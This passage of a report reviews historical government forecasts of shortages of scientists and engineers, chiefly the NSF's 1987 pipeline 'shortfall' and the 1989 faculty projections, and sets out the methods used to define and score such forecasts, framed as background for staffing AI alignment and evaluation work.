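# The track record of government forecasts of scientific workforce shortages, and how to forecast staffing for AI alignment and evaluation

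## What a shortage forecast claims and how it can be checked

A workforce shortage forecast is a prediction that, by some future date, employers will want more people in an occupation than they can find. Governments and their advisers have issued such forecasts for scientists and engineers since the 1950s. In *The Shortage of Scientists and Engineers*, Folk (1968) dates the American series of shortage warnings from the Korean War and says they also covered teachers, professors, nurses and doctors, among others. Officials use the forecasts to decide how many students to fund and how many foreign specialists to admit. Underestimating demand can hold back research and industry by leaving them short of scientists, while overestimating it leaves people with years of training they cannot use. In the late 1980s, analysts predicted a shortage of Americans with doctorates, but many who entered graduate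 school at that time met a poor job market when they finished, according to the National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000).

The question now arises for alignment staff, who work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and for evaluation staff, who test AI systems for dangerous abilities, misbehaviour and weak safeguards. Both occupations are too young to have a long forecasting record, so this report examines forecasts for older scientific occupations.

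Forecasters usually protect themselves by calling their figures projections rather than forecasts. A projection is what would follow if stated assumptions held, while a forecast is what the forecaster expects to happen. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) attached this caution to its figures for engineers in the early 1960s. Folk called such remarks "customary" and noted that a reader could still conclude from the figures that a shortage was coming.

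### Need, demand, vacancies and shortage

Folk counted eight popular uses of the word "shortage". The ones that matter most can give different numbers for the same labour market at the same time, as an invented example shows. A health ministry decides that safe testing of chemicals requires 1,500 toxicologists. This is the need, and it depends on the ministry's standard of safety. At the going salary of $80,000, employers would hire 1,100. This is the demand, and it would be smaller at $100,000. The supply is the 1,000 trained people willing to work at $80,000. Need exceeds supply by 500. The shortage is the gap between demand and supply, which is 100. Employers report 140 vacancies, because on a given day 40 of the 1,000 are between jobs.

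Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013), in *Occupational Labor Shortages*, add that the excess of demand over supply must be "sustained", and that it holds for a particular wage, set of working conditions, place and time. A few vacancies during ordinary turnover are not a shortage. Most economists would not count complaints about applicants' quality either. Veneri (1999), in *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?*, describes employers who got used to a certain calibre of applicant when labour was plentiful and call it a shortage when they have to settle for less, even though a qualified worker fills the job.

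Official reports have often switched between need and demand without notice. In 1962, a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee warned of "impending shortages" and set a goal of 7,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and physical science by 1970. Folk found no definition of a shortage in the panel's report, and no reason for the goal beyond national purposes. The National Planning Association, a research body, projected a deficit of 147,700 scientists and engineers if the country was to maintain its growth, and more than twice as many, 378,000, if it was to achieve its national goals.

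Only a shortage in the market sense tends to correct itself. In *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?*, Butz, Bloom and colleagues (2003) describe how employers bid up salaries, unemployment in the field falls, students notice, and more of them enter. An unmet need does not set off this process. If the ministry trains 500 more toxicologists while employers have money for only 1,100 in total, 400 people will be looking for other work. Butz and colleagues conclude that a policy aimed at an unmet need works to the extent that it raises demand, though cutting the cost of training also helps.

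### Two definitions: pay that rises, and pay that rises too slowly

The economists David Blank and George Stigler gave the first of the two classic definitions in *The Demand and Supply of Scientific Personnel* (1957). They defined a shortage as occurring when the supply of workers in an occupation grows "less rapidly than the number demanded" at recent pay levels (quoted in Folk). Pay then has to rise, so they tested for a shortage by checking whether earnings in the occupation rose relative to earnings elsewhere. When they applied this test to American engineers over the first half of the twentieth century, they found that engineers' relative pay had fallen, which suggested that supply had become increasingly ample up to at least 1955. They saw a small reversal after 1950 but considered it minor.

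Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, replied that nobody had complained about the engineering market until after the Korean War, so only the cross-current was relevant to the complaint. Later figures supported them. Folk extended the series and found that engineers' pay had turned upward at about the time of the Korean War relative to all wage earners and to manufacturing workers, though not clearly relative to the other professions. He concluded that Blank and Stigler "simply published too soon". This matters for scoring shortage claims, because the same test gave opposite results depending on the comparison group and on whether it covered fifty years or ten.

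Arrow and Capron define a shortage in terms of vacancies. In what they called a dynamic shortage, demand keeps growing and pay rises with it but never catches up. Veneri quotes their reasons for the delay. Firms need time to recognise that they cannot hire at their present salaries and to decide on higher ones, and workers need time to learn of the better offers and act on them.

Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics for many linked markets. With a single market it reduces to one line. Let *X* be the shortage in people. Employers raise pay each year by *k* dollars for every unfilled post. Each extra dollar of pay narrows the shortage by *m* people, since it discourages some hiring and attracts some workers. Demand at unchanged pay grows by *e* people a year. Then the yearly change in the shortage is

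*dX/dt = e − mkX*

Starting from zero, the shortage grows and levels off at *e/(mk)* for as long as demand keeps growing. Suppose demand grows by 300 people a year, each extra $1,000 of pay narrows the gap by 100 people, and employers raise pay by $3 a year for each vacancy. The shortage settles at 1,000 people, and pay rises by $3,000 every year. If employers reacted twice as fast, adding $6 per vacancy, the shortage would settle at 500. Pay would still rise by $3,000 a year, because Arrow proves that the long-run rate of increase does not depend on the speed of reaction. In the $3 case, the shortage halves about every 2.3 years once demand stops growing.

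A shortage in Blank and Stigler's sense can occur even when every post is filled, whereas a shortage in Arrow and Capron's sense means that posts stay empty. Relative pay rises in both cases, so it can signal a shortage, but not where employers cannot raise pay. Folk describes public schools with a single salary scale, which could not offer mathematics teachers more than other teachers even though industry did. Unqualified people ended up teaching a substantial part of the mathematics classes, yet a pay index for teachers would have shown nothing unusual.

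### The gap model

Most official forecasts have come from a simpler calculation. A gap model is a method in which the forecaster projects demand and supply separately and subtracts one from the other:

*gap = demand − (existing staff − leavers + new entrants)*

A shortage forecast subtracts the projected supply of workers from the projected demand on the same future date, and a positive result is a projected shortage. Suppose an occupation has 10,000 people today, and the forecaster expects employers to want 14,000 in ten years. If about 300 people leave and 500 join each year, supply will be 10,000 − 3,000 + 5,000 = 12,000, so the projected shortage is 2,000.

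The gap is a modest difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either can change it a lot. If demand is 10 percent lower than forecast, at 12,600, the gap shrinks by 70 percent to 600. If demand is 15 percent lower, at 11,900, there is a surplus of 100. If 400 people leave each year instead of 300, the gap grows by half.

The BLS made a calculation of this kind for the National Science Foundation in 1961. It projected that employment of engineers and scientists would grow by about 85,000 a year up to 1970, and it added 21,000 a year to replace those who died or retired. It compared these 106,000 openings with 48,000 bachelor's degrees a year in engineering and 64,000 in the sciences. Fewer than half of the science graduates were likely to work in science, so supply came to less than 80,000 a year. A second study in 1963 projected a shortage of 267,000 engineers by 1970 but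 a rough balance between supply and demand for scientists.

Folk checked the inputs and found errors in both directions. Colleges granted 325,000 engineering degrees in the 1950s, mostly to people who were under 35 in 1960, but the 1960 census found only 220,000 engineers with degrees in that age group. Many more graduates were leaving engineering, or never entering it, than the BLS had assumed, which would make the true gap larger. But employers were also hiring people without engineering degrees as engineers, which would make the gap smaller.

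Folk wrote that even with sound inputs, it is "hard to say" what a projected deficit means. He thought it very unlikely that 267,000 vacancies would accumulate, since even a few would lead employers to bid for engineers. More likely, industry would employ fewer engineers per worker than it wanted. The National Research Council makes the same point about all models of this kind. They leave out wage changes, immigration, movement between fields and changes in the qualifications that employers accept, so they describe a market before it has adjusted. These omissions can be large. The Council cites figures from the economist Burt Barnow showing that 53.5 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in computer science took a job outside the field. Only a third of people in computer science jobs had a degree in it, so a gap model that counted computer science degrees as supply would have missed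 most of the people doing the work.

### The cobweb

Even a correct account of today's shortage can mislead about when new workers will arrive. Freeman, in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976), explained why engineering might swing between shortage and glut. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) describes the cycle, starting with the founding of NASA in 1958. Demand for engineers jumps, but no new ones can graduate for about four years, so pay jumps too and employers complain of a shortage. The high pay draws students into engineering. When they graduate together, pay falls and people start to talk of a glut. Enrolment then drops, and four years later engineers are scarce again.

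An example with invented numbers shows the swings. At first, 10,000 engineers earn $60,000 each. For every $1,000 that pay rises, employers hire 100 fewer engineers. The same rise attracts 50 more engineers, but only after four years. Then a new programme leads employers to want 3,000 more engineers at any salary.

| Year | Engineers at work | Pay at which employers hire exactly that many | Engineers that this pay will bring four years later |
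|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | $90,000 | 11,500 |
| 4 | 11,500 | $75,000 | 10,750 |
| 8 | 10,750 | $82,500 | 11,125 |
| 12 | 11,125 | $78,750 | 10,938 |

The market is converging on 11,000 engineers at $80,000, and each swing is half the size of the one before. If students responded to pay more strongly than employers do, the swings would grow. A forecaster using a gap model in year 0 would find that employers want 13,000 engineers at the old salary of $60,000 and that 10,000 are at work, and would report a deficit of 3,000. That is three times the eventual increase of 1,000, and the report would appear just as the students who will cause the glut are enrolling.

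Researchers disagree about how well the cobweb model fits engineers. In a 1988 thesis, Syverson reran Freeman's model for 1948–72 and extended it to 1986. He found that it tracked engineering enrolment closely, and that research spending and relative starting salaries were important influences. Folk's evidence from the 1950s and early 1960s fits less well, because engineering's share of first-time male college students was lower in 1964 than in earlier periods even though relative pay had risen. The economists Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen accepted that students respond strongly to the market but questioned the assumption that they consider only current pay. According to the National Research Council's summary of their estimates, students seemed to look ahead and to be put off by large cohorts ahead of them, which makes the swings milder than in a simple cobweb model. Immigration softens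 the swings further. The National Academy of Engineering notes that employers have been able to add engineers within a year since skilled temporary visas were expanded in 1990. The lag still matters a good deal for doctorates, which take much longer than four years.

### Evidence that a shortage was real

No single statistic measures a shortage. Analysts have to combine several, each with a known weakness.

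- Pay relative to other occupations should rise. Starting salaries are especially useful because, as Folk (1966), in *Starting Salaries of Engineers and Scientists*, points out, new entrants are mobile and employers have to compete for them. Fixed salary scales hide the signal.
- Unemployment in the occupation should be low or falling compared with the national rate. Butz and colleagues found the reverse in the 1990s among chemists and recent doctorates in mathematics and biomedicine, whose unemployment rose or levelled off while the national rate fell. American statisticians classify the unemployed by their last job, however, so a programmer who last worked as a cashier counts as an unemployed cashier.
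- Posts should take longer to fill at the going pay. This says more than a count of vacancies, which includes ordinary turnover. The data are often missing: when Veneri wrote, no US agency collected national vacancy figures by occupation.
- Few qualified people should be working outside the field against their wishes. Butz and colleagues treat repeated postdoctoral posts, the temporary research jobs that follow a doctorate, as a possible sign of underemployment. The reason for leaving matters here. A physicist who goes into finance because physics has no jobs is evidence of a surplus, while a mathematics graduate who turns down teaching for better pay in finance may be part of a shortage of teachers.

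Veneri applied several of these tests together to 68 American occupations over 1992–97. To pass, an occupation needed employment growth at least 50 percent faster than average, pay growth at least 30 percent faster, and unemployment at least 30 percent below average. Seven passed, but she found reports of a shortage for only one of them, special education teachers. The other six included dental hygienists and airline pilots. Computer systems analysts failed, although employers were complaining loudly about a shortage of them. Their employment had grown by 77 percent, but their pay had risen by only 13.3 percent, compared with 13.0 percent for all workers. Veneri did not conclude that the complaints were false, since national averages can hide shortages in a region or a specialty. She advised studying occupations case by case, which seems right for any group small enough to be obscured by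 the data for a larger category.

### Scoring a forecast

The simplest test of a forecast is whether the occupation grew or shrank as predicted. BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 reports that the agency got the direction right for 86 percent of occupational groups. But only 4 of the 22 major groups shrank, so predicting growth for every group would have scored almost as well, at 82 percent.

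Percentage error measures the size of a miss:

*percentage error = 100 × (forecast − outcome) / outcome*

To summarize the accuracy of many forecasts, analysts average the percentage errors, ignoring their signs, which gives the mean absolute percentage error. The result depends heavily on whether the errors are measured in growth or in the level of employment. The BLS projected average growth of 6.5 percent over the decade, and the actual figure was 12.9 percent. That is an error of about half in growth, but under 6 percent in the level of employment (106.5 against 112.9, with the starting level at 100). The formula can fail when applied to the gap between demand and supply, because it divides by the actual gap, which is zero if demand and supply turn out equal. It is better to score demand and supply separately.

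The third measure is comparison with a naive benchmark, a simple rule that a forecast must beat to be worth having. BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation* describes the agency's benchmark for occupations, which keeps each occupation's share of total employment constant. For 2014–24, the absolute errors in employment shares, summed over the 22 major occupational groups, were 9.6 percentage points for the BLS projections and 11.5 for the benchmark, so the BLS did modestly better.

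In the earlier example of an occupation with 10,000 people, the forecaster expected demand of 14,000. If total employment in the country grows by 5 percent, the naive rule gives 10,500. If employers turn out to want 11,000, both forecasts were right about the direction, but the forecaster's was 27 percent too high and the rule's was less than 5 percent too low.

A forecaster may object that the assumptions failed, not the method. The BLS attributes its low growth figure partly to the recovery from the 2007–09 recession. The Cleveland Fed (2026), one of the US central bank's regional banks, points out that such projections rest on neutral assumptions and are not designed to predict the sudden arrival of a new technology. This is a fair defence of a projection, but it does not help a student or a ministry that had to act on the number.

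### When the shortage does not come

Suppose the ten years pass and the projected deficit of 2,000 never appears. The forecaster may have been wrong, or people may have believed the forecast and prevented the shortage, with students enrolling and legislators paying for training. A scorer who looks only at the outcome will mark this kind of self-defeating forecast as a failure. But any forecaster whose predicted shortage never appears can claim that the warning worked.

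Checking each term of the gap model separately helps to settle claims that a forecast averted a shortage. If employers did come to want 14,000 people at about the old pay, and entrants rose from 500 to 700 a year, the forecaster was right about demand and new supply closed the gap. If entrants stayed at 500 a year and employers wanted only 12,000 people, there was no shortage to avert. The claim is harder to judge if entrants rose to 600 a year and pay climbed until employers wanted only 13,000 people. The market may then have closed the gap without the forecast, and the order of events is the best guide. If enrolment rose after publication but before pay changed, or if the sponsors of a training law cited the forecast, that is evidence that the forecast helped. Training time also limits what the forecast could have caused, since an engineer who starts a job two years after it was published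 did not begin a four-year degree because of it.

American nursing is the closest to a documented case of a shortage warning that people acted on. Veneri recounts that reports of a nationwide shortage in the late 1980s followed several years of fast-growing hospital demand for nurses and stagnant real earnings. Congress passed laws on nursing education and nurse immigration, and hospitals raised pay, recruited harder and used more overtime. By 1992 the talk of a shortage had stopped. This sequence is consistent with people acting on a warning, but it is at most suggestive, because the warning concerned a shortage that already existed and the wider economy changed at the same time.

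By contrast, the late-1980s forecasts of too few scientists were wrong about demand. The National Research Council lists events that cut demand below what the National Science Foundation's modellers had expected: a recession that squeezed research and education budgets, the end of the Cold War, and a law against mandatory retirement that kept older professors in their posts. None of these was a response to the forecasts. Some students may still have acted on the forecasts, and any who did added to a surplus.

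## The National Science Foundation's shortfall of scientists and the predicted lack of professors

The best known of these forecasts came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the basic research at American universities. In 1984, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the NSF to analyse the balance between supply and demand for scientists and engineers. Its Division of Policy Research and Analysis, under the policy analyst Peter House, published *The Science and Engineering Pipeline* in April 1987. The paper projected a "shortfall" of 692,000 bachelor's degrees in the natural sciences and engineering between 1985 and 2010, but it contained no estimate of demand.

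On 8 April 1992, a congressional subcommittee held a hearing on how the NSF had produced and used its numbers. The published record, *Projecting science and engineering personnel requirements for the 1990s* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 1993), reproduces many of the NSF's internal memos. The NSF had an interest in what the analysis found. *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage* (Mervis, 1991) reports that the NSF's director, Erich Bloch, had asked Peter House to look into the future supply of scientists, and that House did the analysis while Bloch was campaigning to double the agency's budget.

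### How the study produced its number

The number of college-age Americans peaked in the early 1980s and was going to fall through most of the 1990s. House's division multiplied the expected number of 22-year-olds in each future year by a fixed share who would take a degree in the natural sciences or engineering. It then compared the result with a fixed number of degrees from the recent past:

*shortfall = sum over all years of (B − r × P)*

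*P* is the number of 22-year-olds in a year, *r* is the share of them who earn such a degree, and *B* is the past number of degrees. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of 4 million 22-year-olds earn these degrees, which makes 200,000 graduates. If the age group shrinks to 3.4 million and the share stays the same, there are 170,000 graduates, and that year adds 30,000 to the shortfall. The published shortfall of 692,000 averages about 27,000 a year over 26 years.

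Bloch used the result before the study came out. In March 1986 he told a Senate committee that even if the NSF's fields kept attracting students at the 1983 rate, they would produce nearly 700,000 fewer bachelor's degrees over twenty years. A shorthand note on his script has the more cautious wording that there "might" be a shortfall on this assumption. Ray Marr, who indexed and annotated the hearing record, deciphered the note in *Supplement to Projecting Science and Engineering Personnel Requirements for the 1990s*.

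The result depends on *B*, which stood in for demand. Mervis reports that House set *B* to the output of 1984–86, a record high, in a later version that projected a shortfall of 675,000 by 2006. Lowering *B* by 10,000 degrees a year would have cut a 26-year total by up to 260,000. The calculation did not include how many graduates employers would want. House told an NSF advisory panel in January 1991 that his staff had resisted repeated requests for an independent estimate of demand because "the numbers were so weak that we shouldn't do it". Alfred Blumstein, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University who sat on an NSF advisory board, told Mervis that "demography is the easy part" and that the real issue was demand.

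The fixed share *r* was also doubtful. House described it as very stable over three decades in an earlier article, Mervis's *Analysts Debunk Idea Of Scientist Shortage, Citing Defects In Current Economic Models*. But Richard Atkinson, a university chancellor who shared House's worry, said in a 1989 speech, *Supply and Demand for Science and Engineering PhD's*, that the share had fluctuated around 4 percent between 1960 and 1980 and had reached 5.3 percent in 1988. Atkinson said the share would have to reach 6.3 percent by 1996 to keep the number of degrees level, and offered this as a measure of the difficulty. Yet it had just risen by more than a percentage point in about eight years, and a similar rise over the next eight would have offset the fall in the number of 22-year-olds.

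### The number in retelling

Richard Ellis, who directed manpower studies at the American Association of Engineering Societies, traced how the figure reached a local newspaper in Maryland. Marr's supplement reproduces Ellis's table, and the table here draws on it.

| Where the number appeared | Number missing | Who or what was missing | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drafts from House's division | 540,000, rising to 675,000 | People with bachelor's degrees in natural sciences or engineering | 2000 and 2006 |
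| Interim report of a task force on women, minorities and disabled people in science, 1988 | Up to 560,000 | Science and engineering professionals | 2010 |
| *Chronicle of Higher Education*, 1989 | 560,000 | Scientists and engineers | 2000 |
| Women's College Coalition press release, 1989 | About 750,000 | Scientists and engineers | 2000 |
| *Frederick Post*, 1990 | 750,000 | Scientists and engineers | 2000 |

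The number's meaning changed more than its size. The drafts compared future degrees with past degrees. The task force treated the missing graduates as missing professionals, although many science graduates never work in science. The *Chronicle* brought the date forward by ten years, and the newspaper changed "shortfall" to "shortage". A gap of 675,000 over the two decades to 2006 is roughly 34,000 a year, but a reader who learned in 1990 that the country would lack 750,000 scientists by 2000 would have pictured a gap growing by 75,000 a year.

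Congress made the same change of date in the Excellence in Mathematics, Science, and Engineering Education Act of 1990, which, Mervis notes, used the 675,000 figure to justify more federal spending and had the shortage arriving by 2000. House and his deputy, Roger Shull, claimed credit for the number's influence, writing in a book on policy analysis that the argument had "helped to justify President Reagan's proposal to double the NSF budget". Raymond Bye, the NSF's chief lobbyist, denied that the agency had ever tied the figure to a request for money, but conceded that it "probably was useful". Allan Bromley, the president's science adviser, doubted the size of the shortage but answered "Yes, definitely" when asked whether it had helped to build support for a larger budget.

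### The nine reviewers

In 1991 the subcommittee's chairman, Howard Wolpe, asked the NSF how it had checked the study. The agency replied in September with a list of nine reviewers, seven from outside the NSF and two from another of its divisions. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, contacted all nine. Jim Wells, a GAO associate director, presented its findings in testimony (Wells 1992, in *NSF Review*).

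Eight of the nine said they had given no formal review, written or oral. Of these eight, one had discussed the model with House's staff, three may have talked informally about matters related to the study, and four had received copies but sent no comments. The ninth could not remember. NSF officials then said that by "review" they had meant "professional interaction". The agency had also listed the participants in a 1986 workshop as reviewers, but the analyst who organised it told the GAO that they had not discussed the study. The NSF also wrote that an advisory panel of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had approved the NSF's contributions to a 1988 report. The director of that report said that his office had not reviewed the study and that its panels do not approve such things.

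The GAO found nothing wrong with the internal procedure. Officials at several levels had approved the study, and Bloch and his deputy had been heavily involved in developing it. But the NSF's public affairs director refused to issue it as an NSF report, because the agency hardly ever published policy documents of this kind. It went out under the division's name to more than 2,000 people, with a disclaimer that it was not official policy. The division published the study's results eight more times in papers, drafts and a book.

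### "Shortfall" and "shortage"

House defended the study at the hearing by saying that it described a hypothetical situation and that he had never meant it to forecast supply and demand, according to *Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed* (West, 1992). His defence was consistent with how the agency used the word "shortfall", which, according to Wells, meant any gap between a past or expected figure and the actual or revised one. By that definition, a shortfall exists whenever the number of degrees drops below its past level, even if half the graduates cannot find work. By 1991, NSF staff were searching old speeches and testimony to see which word the agency's leaders had used.

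The defence accurately describes the arithmetic but not what the NSF told people. Marr's (2010) annotated index to the hearing record, *Projecting Science and Engineering Personnel Requirements for the 1990s*, lists a paper from House's division saying that, barring major improvements, shortages "will develop". The division called its 1989 working draft *Future Scarcities of Scientists and Engineers*. House and Shull boast in their book that most analysts found the projection "inherently reasonable" and that only a few critics thought market mechanisms would solve the problem. It would be odd to argue this about a calculation that made no claim about the market. Bye admitted to Mervis that the agency had never publicly corrected anyone who quoted the number.

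Walter Massey, who had succeeded Bloch, told the subcommittee that others had used the projection "well beyond its limited utility". According to West, the witnesses concluded that the shortage had "never materialized" and that many fields had a surplus. Teitelbaum, a demographer at the Sloan Foundation, reports that Sherwood Boehlert, the senior Republican, compared Bloch's prediction to shouting "Fire" in a crowded theatre. Bloch had no chance to answer at the hearing, and Marr's index includes Bloch's complaint that the subcommittee had not invited him.

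### Warnings before and after publication

Congress had a good rebuttal to the pipeline study sixteen months before the study appeared. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Demographic Trends and the Scientific and Engineering Workforce* (1985) started from the same facts. The number of 18- to 24-year-olds would fall by 22 percent between 1982 and 1995. If the share taking science and engineering degrees stayed constant, the number of graduates would fall too, but the report called this scenario "unconvincing".

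Its main argument was that the share of 22-year-olds earning science and engineering degrees could change. Counting the social sciences, which the NSF left out, the share was 6.8 percent in 1982, down from 8.2 percent in 1973. A return to the 1973 level would by itself raise the number of degrees by about 20 percent. The office said this would more than offset the demographic decline, which was slightly too optimistic. If the number of 22-year-olds fell by the full 22 percent, the share would have to reach 8.7 percent to compensate, and at 8.2 percent there would be about 6 percent fewer degrees. But more older students and foreign students were enrolling. Employers also had a large reserve to draw on, because fewer than two-thirds of recent science and engineering graduates had joined the science and engineering workforce.

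The office found almost no link between population and the number of doctorates. In the 1960s the number of people aged 22 to 34 grew by 18 percent, while the number of science and engineering doctorates grew by 183 percent. Between 1970 and 1983 the age group grew by more than half, while annual doctorates grew by 1 percent. Students also changed fields quickly. Bachelor's degrees in computer and information science tripled between 1977 and 1982.

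The office said a projected gap between supply and demand would persist only if labour costs hardly affected demand for the final product, pay hardly affected the supply of workers, and neither people from other occupations nor new technology could replace the missing skills. Otherwise, the market would close the gap. The office advised treating shortage predictions "with considerable skepticism".

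House did have an answer on pay. The NSF argued that higher starting salaries had shown little correlation with the number of science and engineering degrees, which would mean that raising pay would not help. In 1988, someone at the agency wrote a good objection on one of House's memos. School preparation in science might have been getting worse over the same period, in which case higher pay could have been preventing a significant decline in degrees.

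Other staff had noticed early that the calculation left out demand. In October 1985, Charles Dickens, of the NSF's statistical division, wrote beside a draft statement predicting growing shortages of doctorates that a "shortage depends on demand as well as supply". A month later, Myles Boylan, who in 1991 was an analyst in House's own division, wrote that bachelor's graduates in the sciences had outnumbered jobs in their fields for decades, and that future supply would probably be adequate even if the number of graduates fell considerably. He made an exception for engineering, where graduates and vacancies matched more closely. Boylan also checked an earlier forecast made with the best models of its day. Using data up to 1978, it had predicted 20,600 doctorates in science and engineering for 1982. Universities awarded 16,237, so the forecast was 27 percent too high after four years. Leonard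 Lederman, a colleague who commented on the draft, thought Boylan was too pessimistic about forecasting, but he also wanted earlier "chicken-little" shortage statements to be compared with what had happened.

The dispute intensified in 1989, when Joel Barries and Mary Golladay of the statistical division wrote critical reviews of the *Future Scarcities* draft and House rejected them. The agency brought in a business school dean to settle the dispute. In 1990, the president of the National Academy of Engineering and a senior official of the National Research Council publicly criticised the shortage claims. At the advisory panel's January 1991 meeting, the statistician Edward Tufte objected to a chart on which House compared changes in two series of degrees, one starting from 200,000 and the other from 800,000. House agreed that a common scale would flatten one of the curves. The following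 month, Golladay warned against having "a single group both making the projections" and using them to argue for policy.

### Bowen and Sosa's missing professors

Some forecasts published in 1989 did estimate demand. The most influential was Bowen and Sosa's *Prospects for Faculty in the Arts and Sciences*. William Bowen, a former president of Princeton University, then ran the Mellon Foundation, and the *New York Times* put the book on its front page. The book covered professors with doctorates in the arts and sciences at four-year institutions, who made up about a third of all full-time academic staff, according to Gamson, Finnegan and Youn.

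Bowen and Sosa projected the numbers of vacancies and candidates and compared them. Vacancies came from professors leaving and from changes in student numbers. They estimated departures using exit probabilities, the chances that professors would leave over each five-year period. Other forecasters soon borrowed these probabilities. NCASA (1991), a study by associations of area specialists, used the book's more conservative "standard quit" version to project losses in its own fields.

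Bowen and Sosa concluded that more than half of the professors of 1987 would probably be gone by 2002. They expected the job market to begin tightening as early as 1992–97, with about four candidates for every five positions in 1997–2002. In the humanities and social sciences, there might be as few as seven for every ten, as Ehrenberg's *Projections of Shortages* recounts. They expected departures to be fairly steady, without unusual bunching, although the press often attributed the predicted shortage to a wave of retirements. In a passage quoted in Bousquet's *The Rhetoric of "Job Market"*, they said the four-to-five ratio would follow "if present trends persist" and could continue unless there were significant adjustments or changes of policy.

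Others shared Bowen and Sosa's expectation. The Office of Technology Assessment had doubts about the general shortage, but it made an exception for academia because demographic trends have more influence there. It reported an expert consensus that academic hiring would be weak for a decade and then surge between 1995 and 2010.

### Atkinson's 7,500 missing doctorates a year

In February 1989, Atkinson spoke to the governing board of the University of California about doctorates in the natural sciences and engineering. His full calculation for the first years of the twenty-first century follows.

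| Part of the market | Assumption | PhDs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Industry and government demand | Industry keeps creating 5,500 posts a year, as it has since 1977, and employers replace retirees | 9,500 |
| University demand | Universities replace over 4,500 retiring professors a year and keep the ratio of staff to students constant as enrolment grows | 8,500 |
| **Total demand** | | **18,000** |
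| US citizens | 2.25 doctorates per thousand 30-year-olds, the 1986 rate | 7,000 |
| Foreign citizens | 5,000 doctorates, with 70 percent of recipients staying in the country | 3,500 |
| **Total supply** | | **10,500** |

Atkinson predicted a shortfall of 7,500 a year, more than the number of US citizens he expected to graduate. His forecast assumed that several quantities would stay constant for fifteen years. For example, he fixed foreign doctorates at 5,000 a year, though he told his audience that the foreign share had been rising in every field. If demand were a quarter lower, at 13,500, and supply a quarter higher, at 13,125, fewer than 400 posts a year would stay empty.

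He acknowledged that slower economic growth or deep cuts in federal research money, for example, could prove him wrong, but thought that only "very pessimistic assumptions" about demand would eliminate the gap. He also rejected relying on the market, because he thought higher pay would play a limited role, act too late and set industry bidding against universities for the same people. He asked instead for at least 3,000 new federal fellowships a year, which would eventually cost $300 million annually.

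Atkinson repeated the warning in February 1990 as president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. In the association's press release, he called it "nothing less than a scandal" that the proportion of young Americans choosing science had not grown (AAAS, 1990). He also gave a much larger headline figure than before, predicting that demand for scientists would exceed supply by almost 400,000 by 2000 (The Scientist, 1990). Morton Lefar, a chemical company executive, disagreed in the same article, arguing that students were behaving perfectly rationally.

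### What new doctorates found

In the first half of the 1990s, most new PhDs faced the worst job market in at least two decades, according to the University of California's *Workforce Projections and Job Market Trends for Graduate and Professional Degree Recipients* (1999). In April 1993, 14 percent of recent humanities PhDs were involuntarily working part-time or outside their field, and another 11 percent held temporary jobs. Unemployment among PhDs stayed well below the national rate, and most eventually found some kind of work. But Stanford Magazine's *Pecking at Crumbs* cites a National Research Council finding that 62 percent of science PhDs held permanent jobs six years after graduating in 1995, compared with 89 percent in 1973.

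Bowen and Sosa's critical period began in 1997. At the end of 1998, the American Historical Association (1999) reported that for the fifth year running, universities had awarded more than three history doctorates for every two junior posts advertised. That is over fifteen new PhDs for every ten posts, compared with as few as seven in the forecast for the humanities and social sciences. The comparison is rough, because history is only one discipline and the association did not count candidates left over from earlier years, who made the competition worse. The association did see a growing number of retirements creating openings, so part of the predicted demand was arriving, but there were far too few openings for the number of people waiting. A recent English PhD called the promise of 1989 "the Big Lie", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *US humanities PhDs can't get academic jobs*.

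The supply of new doctorates had also grown, by more than 30 percent between 1986 and 1996, though forecasters had expected it to stay level. The University of California attributes this partly to the shortage predictions, but the length of doctoral training limits how much they can explain. Science doctorates take about six years and humanities doctorates seven or eight, so a student who enrolled because of the 1989 forecasts would have finished in 1995 at the earliest. Bloch's warnings of 1986 could have affected graduations from about 1992. Most of the increase before then must have had other causes.

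### Why the forecasts missed

The National Research Council blamed the recession, the end of the Cold War and the end of mandatory retirement, all of which reduced the number of openings for new PhDs. According to the University of California, states were also moving money from universities to health care, prisons and schools during the recession, and public colleges hired fewer professors than planned. Defence firms, which employed many scientists and engineers with doctorates, shrank.

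The retirement law delayed departures but did not prevent them, which matters for any forecast that gives dates. If every professor due to retire stays two more years, almost no one retires for two years, and each later vacancy also comes two years late. A student who finished a doctorate during the delay could not easily wait for those jobs to open.

The Council faulted the models for leaving out the ways in which a market adjusts, which made their errors worse, though no one could fairly blame Bowen, Sosa or Atkinson for failing to foresee the collapse of the Soviet Union. The Council thought that regularly updated models would have given an earlier warning that the market was turning. It quotes the economist George Johnson, who counted at least ten outside influences on such a market. Only two or three of them, mainly the age structure of the population, can be predicted well for twenty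 years or more. The pipeline study relied almost entirely on those few predictable influences.

Atkinson predicted that employers would be unable to find enough people. The pipeline study had no demand figure that a recession could reduce, so the same shocks could not have made it right or wrong. Its error was to treat a past peak in degrees as a measure of what the country would need.

The most thorough examination of these models is a 1993 review by Larry Leslie and Ronald Oaxaca. The National Research Council concluded from it that virtually every model had at least one of three problems, and many had all of them: wrong assumptions about how the market worked, flawed or badly grouped data, and unforeseen events. A group of federal agencies used the same review in its *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1993). The group concluded that accurate predictions of shortages or surpluses several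 years ahead were impossible and would probably remain so, especially because demand depends on the business cycle and world events. It still considered projections useful for understanding causes and signalling large changes. Because it could not tell whether the weak market of 1993 would last, it advised against cutting support for graduate students.

### A forecast of surplus, and the advice of 2000

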